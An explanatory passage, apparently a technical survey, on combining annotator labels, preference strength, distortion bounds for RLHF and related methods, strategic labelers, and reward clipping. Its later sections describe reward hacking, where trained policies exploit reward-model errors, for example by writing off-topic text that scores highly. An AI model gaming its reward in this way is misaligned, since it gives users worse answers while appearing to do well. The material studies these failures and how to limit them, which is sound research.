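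| Training labels | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator's label | 90% | 73% | 46% |
| Majority of 5 | 91% | 77% | 51% |
| Majority of 25 | 93% | 83% | 63% |

With raw labels, the steep drop between the first two groups pulls the line below 50% in group 2, so the model wrongly predicts "no" there. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Majority voting raises the 55% agreement, and five annotators are just enough to correct the prediction.

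Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that training on raw labels can fail almost completely. For any standard two-class loss, they construct data on which some linear classifier is optimal, but training on raw labels gives weights nearly perpendicular to the right ones. Training on majority votes approaches the best classifier as the number of annotators per example grows, provided the model class contains that classifier. With three or more classes, training on raw labels can fail even with Gaussian features and a formula that is wrong only in a tiny region.

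They simulated a case with three classes and two features, in which the logistic formula was correct near the origin but greatly understated annotators' uncertainty further out. They varied the number of annotators, $m$, from 1 to 1,024, first with the number of examples fixed at 10,000 and then with the total number of labels fixed at 640,000, which left only 625 examples when $m$ was 1,024. The simulations supported the theory that majority labels recover the right classifier as $m$ grows.

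It is unclear how many annotators this takes in practice. For one common two-class loss, Cheng and Duchi's general guarantee does not apply to a classifier within five percentage points of the best achievable error rate until each example has about 47,000 labels. They call the bound conservative, and five labels per example were enough in the three-group example, but few datasets have even five.

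Their ranking example shows a different benefit of combining labels. Each observation records that one item beat another, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the observation is "$i$ beat $j$". With three or more items, the target ranking orders them by

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{l \neq j} p_{lj}}$$

which adds up, over all rivals $j$, the share of $j$'s defeats that $i$ inflicted. Cheng and Duchi prove that no convex loss applied to one comparison at a time can always recover this ranking. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, which makes its minimum easy to find.)

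The proof uses a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each item accounts for all of one rival's defeats, so all three have a score of 1, however often each comparison occurs. A slight change in the probabilities can make any order of the items correct. For a convex loss to produce the correct order after every such change, equal scores must minimise it at the tie. But the tie persists even if nearly every observation is "C beat A", so equal scores must also minimise the loss for that observation alone. Training with such a loss could never make a model rank C above A, which contradicts the assumption that the loss works.

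If there are at least as many comparisons per prompt as items, the developer can solve the problem by calculating each item's shares of its rivals' defeats, adding them up, and training the model to predict the totals by least squares. This works because the shares depend on several comparisons together. The method supports combining labels before training, but not reducing them to one winner, since the combined signal keeps a number for every item. The Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models is convex and uses one comparison at a time, so the impossibility result applies to it. The theorem doesn't show how often real preferences would cause a failure.

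### One opponent among five

None of these results accounts for an annotator who tries to mislead the model. Suppose one of the five always says no when the right answer is yes. A majority for yes then requires at least three of the four honest annotators to say yes. If each does so with probability $p$, the probability of a yes majority is $4p^3(1-p) + p^4$. The table compares this probability with the share of yes labels, which a model trained on every label would learn.

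| Honest annotators say yes | Majority, all five honest | Majority, one opponent | Share, all five honest | Share, one opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 84% | 65% | 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 72% |

When honest annotators are 90% reliable, the opponent moves the majority by only 4 points and the share by 18. At 70%, the majority moves further than the share, and at 60% the opponent pushes both below one half. Majority voting protects a model where honest annotators agree, but not on close calls. An opponent who can choose which examples to label would concentrate on close calls, and may have more influence if they can also exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer. The same arithmetic applies to votes among a model's own answers, where repeated mistakes have the same effect as the opponent's labels.

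### Disagreement that isn't noise

So far, each example has had one right answer, and disagreement has made it harder to find. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when it comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. Better instructions can remove the noise, but discarding the signal hides real differences among the people the model is supposed to serve.

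Much of the disagreement in preference data comes from differences in taste or interpretation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per comparison. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. In a hand-checked sample, factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

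More labels don't necessarily resolve disagreement between annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. In the cyberbullying data of *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), all five annotators chose the same severity for only 4.1% of comments.

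Whether a 70–30 split among annotators should become 70% confidence depends on the question. If it is a matter of taste, the model should learn the 70%, and reporting 84% would be overconfident. If it has a right answer, the share of votes need not match the probability of being right, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates. Suppose five annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The majority answer is then 70% likely to be right after a three-to-two vote, 93% after a four-to-one vote, and 99% after a unanimous vote. Using the vote shares of 60%, 80% and 100% as confidence would be wrong each time, and so would reporting 84% in every case.

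Keeping every label lets a developer postpone this choice. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes methods that train a separate model for each annotator, or for each cluster of similar annotators, and take a vote among the models' predictions only at the end. Developers often can't do this with public datasets because the individual labels aren't released. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had previously been public only with merged labels, and the HelpSteer2 release also left out examples with high disagreement.

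However, keeping every annotator's label doesn't guarantee that a model will represent their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or all labels. On pairs where annotators agreed, models gave the response they favoured an average probability of 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all labels. But even the all-label models treated divided pairs much like agreed ones. The researchers had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread can indicate divided opinion. Its AUROC, here the chance of rating a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher than that of standard models.

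Some disagreements also reflect a badly defined label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive", and trained models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. Neither alternative to majority labels recovered accuracy on these posts, although calibration improved. In 73% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels, they had highlighted largely the same words as evidence but disagreed about which category those words belonged in. Defining the two categories better might therefore help more than changing how the labels are combined.

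## Should people say how strongly they prefer an answer?

Developers who keep every annotator's label still usually train on comparisons that leave out how strong each preference was. Whether asking about strength is worthwhile depends on how much people's choices already reveal about it and whether people have a reason to exaggerate.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

The Bradley–Terry formula, which earlier turned reward gaps into probabilities, can also describe one person's choices. If answer *x* has utility $u(x)$ for that person, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person chooses *x* over *y* with probability

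$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures consistency. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and when $\beta$ is very large people always choose the answer they prefer.

Suppose 60 people gain 0.1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40 people gain 1 from B and nothing from A. The average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. If everyone always votes for their favourite, A wins by 60 to 40 even though B is far better on average. With $\beta = 1$, the 60 people choose A only 52.5% of the time, because they hardly care, and the other 40 choose it 26.9% of the time. A's share of the comparisons is then

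$$0.6 \times 0.525 + 0.4 \times 0.269 = 0.42$$

and B wins. The table shows what happens as people become more consistent.

| $\beta$ | The 60 choose A | The 40 choose B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A developer might treat the inconsistency as noise, ask everyone the same question many times and keep each person's most frequent answer. With 25 answers per person (and $\beta = 1$), B is still ahead. With 1,001, A gets about 57% of the votes, because keeping only the most frequent of so many answers removes the evidence that most of A's supporters barely cared.

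This evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake for them. Someone who answers trivial questions carefully will seem to care strongly about them, and someone who misreads an important question will seem indifferent to it.

### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from learning with comparisons instead of utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the method selects, given unlimited comparisons:

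$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_x \text{AvgUtil}(x)}{\text{AvgUtil}(f)}$$

A distortion of 1 means no loss. A method that picked A in the example would have a ratio of 0.40/0.06, or 6.7, for that population.

Some loss is unavoidable because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. At $\beta = 5$, a preference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the preferred answer 12 points above one half, and a preference of 1 raises it 49 points. A preference ten times as strong therefore counts only about four times as much.

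Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to hide the best answer. Suppose there are many possible answers. One of them is worth 1 to 19.9% of people, who gain nothing from the rest. Everyone else gains 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from that one. At $\beta = 5$, every pair of answers then splits people evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but no method that sees one comparison per person can find it. Making the weak preferences weaker still pushes the ratio up to a general lower bound on distortion,

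$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$.

The bound is lowest when people are most inconsistent, but inconsistent choices also take more data to interpret. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a guarantee in which halving $\beta$ doubles the utility that can be lost to a given error in the measured preferences.

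Training methods differ in how close they come to this bound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, then trains the policy (the model's distribution over answers) on that reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

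| Method | Distortion with no constraint | Distortion when the policy must stay near a reference |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about $\beta$ and about $\beta^2/4$ | at least exponential in $\beta$, and unlimited for some ways of pairing answers |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per person | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |

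The entries are approximations for large $\beta$. Nash learning reaches the lower bound because the best policy can't beat Nash learning's policy in more than half of comparisons, so the curve distorts only the comparison between those two policies. RLHF ranks answers by how they do against other answers, and the proof of its upper bound applies the same factor twice.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF's ranking as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn rivals. If developers first reduce each pair to a majority label, as many prominent projects do, the rule becomes Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, and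 B beats C with 95%. Copeland's rule puts A first because it beats both rivals, while Borda's puts B first because it wins 72% of its comparisons on average, compared with 51% for A. The margins that majority labels discard can also be evidence of how strongly people prefer an answer.

### When staying close to a reference makes things worse

In practice, RLHF limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy makes answers much more likely than the reference does.

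Gölz and colleagues show how this limit can cause an exponential loss. In their example, $\beta = 10$ and there are three answers. For 9,998 people in 10,000, *a* is worth 0.1, *b* is worth 0 and *c* is worth 1. For the other two, *b* is worth 1 and the other answers are worth 0. Answer *c* appears in comparisons 100,000 times as often as either *a* or *b*, so nearly all the reward model's data on *a* and *b* comes from comparisons with *c*. In those comparisons, *b* wins 2.5 times in 10,000, because two people strongly prefer it, while *a* wins only 2.2 times. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*.

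That mistake would be harmless if the policy could choose *c*. But if the reference policy almost never produces *c*, the constraint effectively prevents the trained policy from choosing it, leaving only *a* and *b*. As the reference probability of *c* approaches zero, RLHF puts nearly all the policy's probability on *b*, whose average utility is 500 times lower than *a*'s.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference policy produces. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and find, in a representative regime, a distortion of order $\beta B$ up to logarithmic factors. *B* bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two probabilities never differ by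 more than a factor of ten, *B* is 2.3. When they match, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant. In the example, most comparisons drawn from the reference policy would be between *a* and *b*, and *a* would win 73% of these.

The reply's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The result supports that claim for developers who collect comparisons between their own model's answers, but supports it less for those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers, because the mismatch may then be large.

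Both papers deal with worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and reported the loss for the worst-off of six overlapping groups. When simulated choices always followed the ratings, which makes the theoretical bound infinite, Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28. At $\beta = 4$ it was 1.27, so the extra information in inconsistent choices made almost no difference.

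Knowing who was choosing helped more. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups lowered the figure to 1.08, compared with 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often without any learning. Nash learning had raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

Developers can also learn how strongly people prefer an answer without asking them directly. Halpern and colleagues point out that with only one comparison per person, developers can't tell whether a crowd is indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. Response times also carry information about preference strength.

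### The case for not asking

Asking people how strongly they prefer something gives an advantage to those who exaggerate. Suppose five people report how much they want some feature in a model's answers, and their true values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last person reports 2.0 instead, the mean rises from 0.40 to 0.68, while the median stays at 0.40. Someone above the median can only move it by reporting a value below it, which moves the median further from what they want. This makes the median strategyproof here, meaning nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

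People can exaggerate even when they give only binary choices. If the model infers strength from consistency, they can do so by choosing their preferred answer every time. In the first example, with $\beta = 1$, if the 60 people who slightly prefer A always chose it and the other 40 went on choosing as before, A's share would rise from 42% to 71%. Reducing each person's choices to a single vote would remove the advantage of faking consistency, along with the honest evidence of strength.

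In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who want to influence the trained policy. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and the goal is to maximize the average reward across labelers. For one existing method, they construct a case in which a single labeler makes the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about a feature that no one cares about.

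In the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter out of five can satisfy only that voter, and choosing between two fixed options fails if everyone dislikes both.

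Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's comparisons separately. This gives a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the labeler's weights.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights from those regions, take the median across labelers, one feature at a time.
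4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The method requires rewards that are linear in the features, and a policy that can adjust each feature independently, for instance by making answers shorter without making them less polite. Each labeler's comparisons must also cover the full range of policies that a lie might produce, not only good ones. Under these conditions, with *n* comparisons per labeler and *d* features, the most a labeler can gain by lying is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the labeler's data cover those policies.

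If the weights are known exactly, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The best policy pushes a feature as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and with an odd number of labelers, the median weight has the same sign as most of their weights. The drawback is the same as in the example with 60 and 40 people. If three labelers give a feature a weight of +0.1 and two give it −1, the average is −0.34, so the group would be better off with less of the feature, but the policy adds more because the median is +0.1.

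The guaranteed loss in average reward, leaving out logarithmic and coverage factors, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ shrinks as labelers join, because the proof relies on the median of their weights approaching the average. The median does so when weights are spread symmetrically, but not when most labelers have mild preferences and a minority have strong ones, as in the example. Because the other term has a factor of *k*, keeping it as small for ten labelers as for one would require 100 times as many comparisons from each labeler. This factor remains even when all the labelers want the same thing and there is nothing to protect against.

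### Soft labels in preference optimization

Annotators who judge answers to strangers' questions usually have less reason to exaggerate, so the practical problem is how training should use a preference such as "70% for the first answer". *Conservative DPO*, a variant of DPO, treats the 70% as a target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposed treating it as a weight.

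Let *h* be the gap between the rewards that the policy implicitly gives the two answers. It starts at zero and grows as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. For a soft label *p* of at least one half, the losses are

$$\text{binary DPO:} \quad -\log \sigma(h)$$

$$\text{conservative DPO:} \quad -p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

$$\text{geometric DPO:} \quad -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)h\big)$$

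At *h* = 0, binary DPO pushes towards the preferred answer with a strength of 0.5 whatever the soft label is. The other two push with a strength of *p* − 0.5, so both barely push on close calls. Those two differ later in training. The table gives the strength of the push once *h* has reached 2. Negative numbers mean a push back towards the less preferred answer.

| Soft label | Binary | Conservative | Geometric |
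|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Conservative DPO trains the policy towards $\sigma(h) = p$, where its implied preferences match the labels. This is good for calibration, but the policy also has to write answers, and reproducing a 55–45 split doesn't help it find the best one. The 2024 paper shows this conflict in a toy problem with 100 possible actions and training data concentrated partly on poor ones. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most likely action was a poor one. Binary and geometric DPO shifted probability towards actions with high rewards.

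The paper then compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and a planning task. Geometric averaging consistently improved results, with the largest gains on data where most labels showed only modest confidence. Conservative DPO used the same soft labels but did poorly on those data, so the benefit of keeping the detail depended on the loss function. Google's PaLM 2-L model supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show whether split votes among people would work as well.

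### Asking for "slightly better" and "much better"

A scale with a few levels is a middle course between a bare choice and a number. The developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, but treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The paper argues for keeping the levels, on the condition that labels are right on average. If *Z* is the label's numerical value, the condition is

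$$E[Z] = P(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

where the right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. Binary labels satisfy the condition if 80% of them are 1 and the rest 0, which gives a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also mark a tie, worth 0.5, the condition holds with 60% ones and 40% ties, and the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind can't raise a standard measure of how easily a reward model fits noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, including on types of data they hadn't seen in training.

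The condition is strong because annotators have to know what number "slightly better" stands for. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that it means 75% of people would prefer the first answer. If annotators use the phrase when only 60% would, every such label is too high, and collecting more labels doesn't correct the error.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid assigning numbers in advance. Their model learns thresholds $\zeta_k$ along with the rewards. If *s* is the difference between two answers' rewards, the probability that an annotator's label is at level *k* or lower is

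$$P(\text{level} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

If annotators use "much better" freely, training can lower the threshold for it and leave the rewards alone.

Researchers trained three language models as reward models on the seven-level labels of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks. They compared learned thresholds, spaced the same in both directions, with three simpler ways of using preference strength: requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, giving stronger preferences more weight, and converting levels to soft labels such as 95% or 75%. Learned thresholds scored best overall in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Soft labels scored lowest of the three simpler methods in 8, which fits other evidence that fixed numerical codes are a fragile way to preserve preference strength.

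Afsharrad and colleagues report only one comparison with plain Bradley–Terry training, which ignores strength, and it covers one model and one benchmark. Errors fell from 433 to 282. The average reward gap in favour of the wrong answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5, although part of that drop may reflect scale, since the method penalises large thresholds and so tends to keep all reward gaps small. Strength was also hard to recover after training. When they fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the simpler methods, the best predicted the exact strength level for 16% of new examples, compared with 30% when the thresholds and rewards were trained together.

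The method still worked well when the labels were corrupted. Moving every label by one level left the average benchmark score between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels, and replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no measurable harm. Neither test simulated an annotator who marks every preference as the strongest possible to get their way.

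## Does clipping a reward stop a model from exploiting it?

Researchers clipped rewards long before they used rewards to train chatbots. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play dozens of Atari video games with one set of training settings. A point in Pong is worth 1 and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man up to 1,600, so DQN's developers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 to make the same settings work across games. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that clipping also changed the agents' goal. Most rewards in these games are larger than 1, so a ghost counted the same as a pellet, and agents learned to collect as many rewards as possible regardless of their value.

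Clipping helped mainly by keeping training updates to a manageable size. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested agents that each played 57 games. The standard agent's median score was about 60% of human level with clipping and close to 0% without it. An agent that automatically rescaled its learning targets for each game hardly needed clipping, since it reached 110% with clipping and 101% without. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), many later Atari agents used a smooth function that compresses large values without making them equal.

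Alignment training adds another reason to clip, which is that a very high score may be a mistake.

### Why the highest scores are suspect

A response's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Training selects for high $U$, and so partly for high $X$. Even if the errors average zero over all responses, they are positive on average among the highest-scoring responses.

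How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are independent of quality with variance 3. The table gives the expected quality of a response with a given score, first for Gaussian errors and then for heavy-tailed errors from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom.

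| Score | Expected quality, Gaussian errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

If errors are Gaussian, a higher score always means a better response on average, but if they are heavy-tailed, a score of 20 most likely belongs to an ordinary response with an enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises.

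Clipping at 3 would treat a score of 20 like a score of 3. The output would still earn the maximum reward, but much less than it would without clipping. Huber's estimator similarly clips large deviations to limit their influence.

### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit exploitation. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. (This $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the consistency of people's choices.)

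Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy tails defeat this protection. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. To build one, take the reference policy and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and costs roughly

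$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r > t)}$$

The table shows the cost of adding at least 10 to the average reward in this way.

| Rewards above | New probability of such responses | KL cost if $P(r>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL cost if $P(r>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, more extreme responses are so rare under the reference policy that using them doesn't reduce the KL penalty, but with the heavy tail, the penalty falls towards zero as the responses get more extreme. The policy in the heavy-tailed case behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time and occasionally writes something with an extremely high score, so its average reward rises sharply while its true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being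 a good measure once it becomes a target.

A bounded reward rules this out. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has a known form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyse reward hacking in image generators:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference. For $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. An exploit that the reference policy writes once in a billion responses then stays rarer than once in 45,000, but one that it writes once in a thousand could take over. For $\beta = 0.01$, the factor has 44 digits and the bound offers no practical protection. Bounding the reward helps most when the penalty is strong and the exploit is rare to begin with.

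The bound also has to apply to each response separately. If a developer applies a bounded function to the *average* reward, a few enormous scores can bring the result close to its maximum. The best policy then stays near the reference for everything else, and quality doesn't improve.

### Light tails aren't enough

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models and mostly didn't find them. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly Gaussian. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write this string that raising its probability to 1% would increase KL divergence by 13.35 units and the average reward by only about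 0.02.

However, a reward model that looks safe on ordinary responses can produce heavy-tailed rewards under attack. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to attack a reward model received heavy-tailed rewards despite a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its score from the attacked model kept rising, while its score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

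Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results when they depend on a response's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly. For middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, its errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If quality follows a standard Gaussian, about 97% of the responses that score above 3 are middling, and clipping at 3 still gives them all the maximum reward. Clipping can also fail when the reward model learns errors from bad training data. In one experiment, it helped when 10% of the preferences were spurious but failed at 20%.

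### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smooth alternative to a hard limit, called Preference As Reward (PAR):

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the new response, and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its score for a response to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the probability that a person would prefer the new response. The reward is 0.50 when the two scores are equal, 0.88 when the new response scores 2 points higher, 0.98 when it scores 4 points higher and 0.9997 when it scores 8 points higher.

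The method follows two principles. First, rewards should be bounded. Fu and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline. Very large rewards make these predictions unstable, which makes the advantages unreliable. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. Fu and colleagues found that pushing for higher scores was fairly safe early in training, when responses resemble the reference, but that the highest scores often came from exploits. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training starts, and its slope has fallen by 93% once a response's score exceeds the reference's by 4.

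Subtracting the reference score matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If typical scores were around 6, $\sigma(r)$ without the subtraction would be nearly flat from the start. In the experiments, $\sigma(r)$ alone did much worse than PAR, which needed only one reference response per prompt.

Fu and colleagues also prove that replacing PAR's reward with a random yes or no, where yes has probability $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, would leave the average update unchanged but make individual updates vary more. Among all rewards with the same average for each response, the probability itself gives the least variance, so coarsening it to one bit only adds noise.

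### What happened in training

The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, and two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The reward model matched about 70% of held-out preferences. Without reward shaping, PPO produced obvious reward hacking. One model, asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens". Another, asked to compare prices in the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

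The table gives length-adjusted win rates for models trained on UltraFeedback against the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses.

| Reward used in PPO | After one full pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
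| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set, so it can do slightly worse here than the final model.)

PAR did not change the model's peak quality, but it prevented the later collapse, which gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell. The paper's abstract reports that PAR beat competing methods by at least five points, but its table shows a lead of 3.8 points over the next best method, or 4.4 without the length adjustment.

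When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, PAR's win rate held up while those of its two closest competitors fell. But they say the model will eventually hack the reward if training runs long enough. One reason may be that PAR keeps rewarding the model for moving into a range where the scores are unreliable. In their calibration data, predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8, but beyond that, higher predictions went with lower win rates. The sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope at 0.8, so PAR still gives the model more reward for going higher.

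Results with other models and algorithms were mixed. PAR prevented collapses on a larger Gemma model trained with A2C, a simpler algorithm with a critic. On Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with PAR. DPO reached about 74%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO finished slightly higher with the unshaped reward (84%) than with PAR (81%).

### Hard and smooth limits

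Hard limits can reduce hacking, even though the clipped reward in the table failed. That clip used the running mean of the scores, so its upper limit could rise as the model learned to get higher scores. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues used fixed ceilings, such as $\min(r, 5)$, and lowering the ceiling reduced hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it. Without reward shaping, hacking began when the average score reached about 6, a level that models trained with PAR never exceeded.

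A fixed hard ceiling removes all incentive to raise the score beyond it. If developers knew that scores became unreliable once the lead passed 1.4 (where the predicted preference is 0.8), they could put the ceiling there. A smooth limit is safer when they don't know the threshold, because it still distinguishes good responses from excellent ones if the threshold is higher than expected.

Either kind of limit does harm when extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

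PPO and GRPO also include a different operation called clipping, which applies to probabilities instead of rewards. If $\rho$ is the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability before the update, and $A$ is the advantage, they maximise

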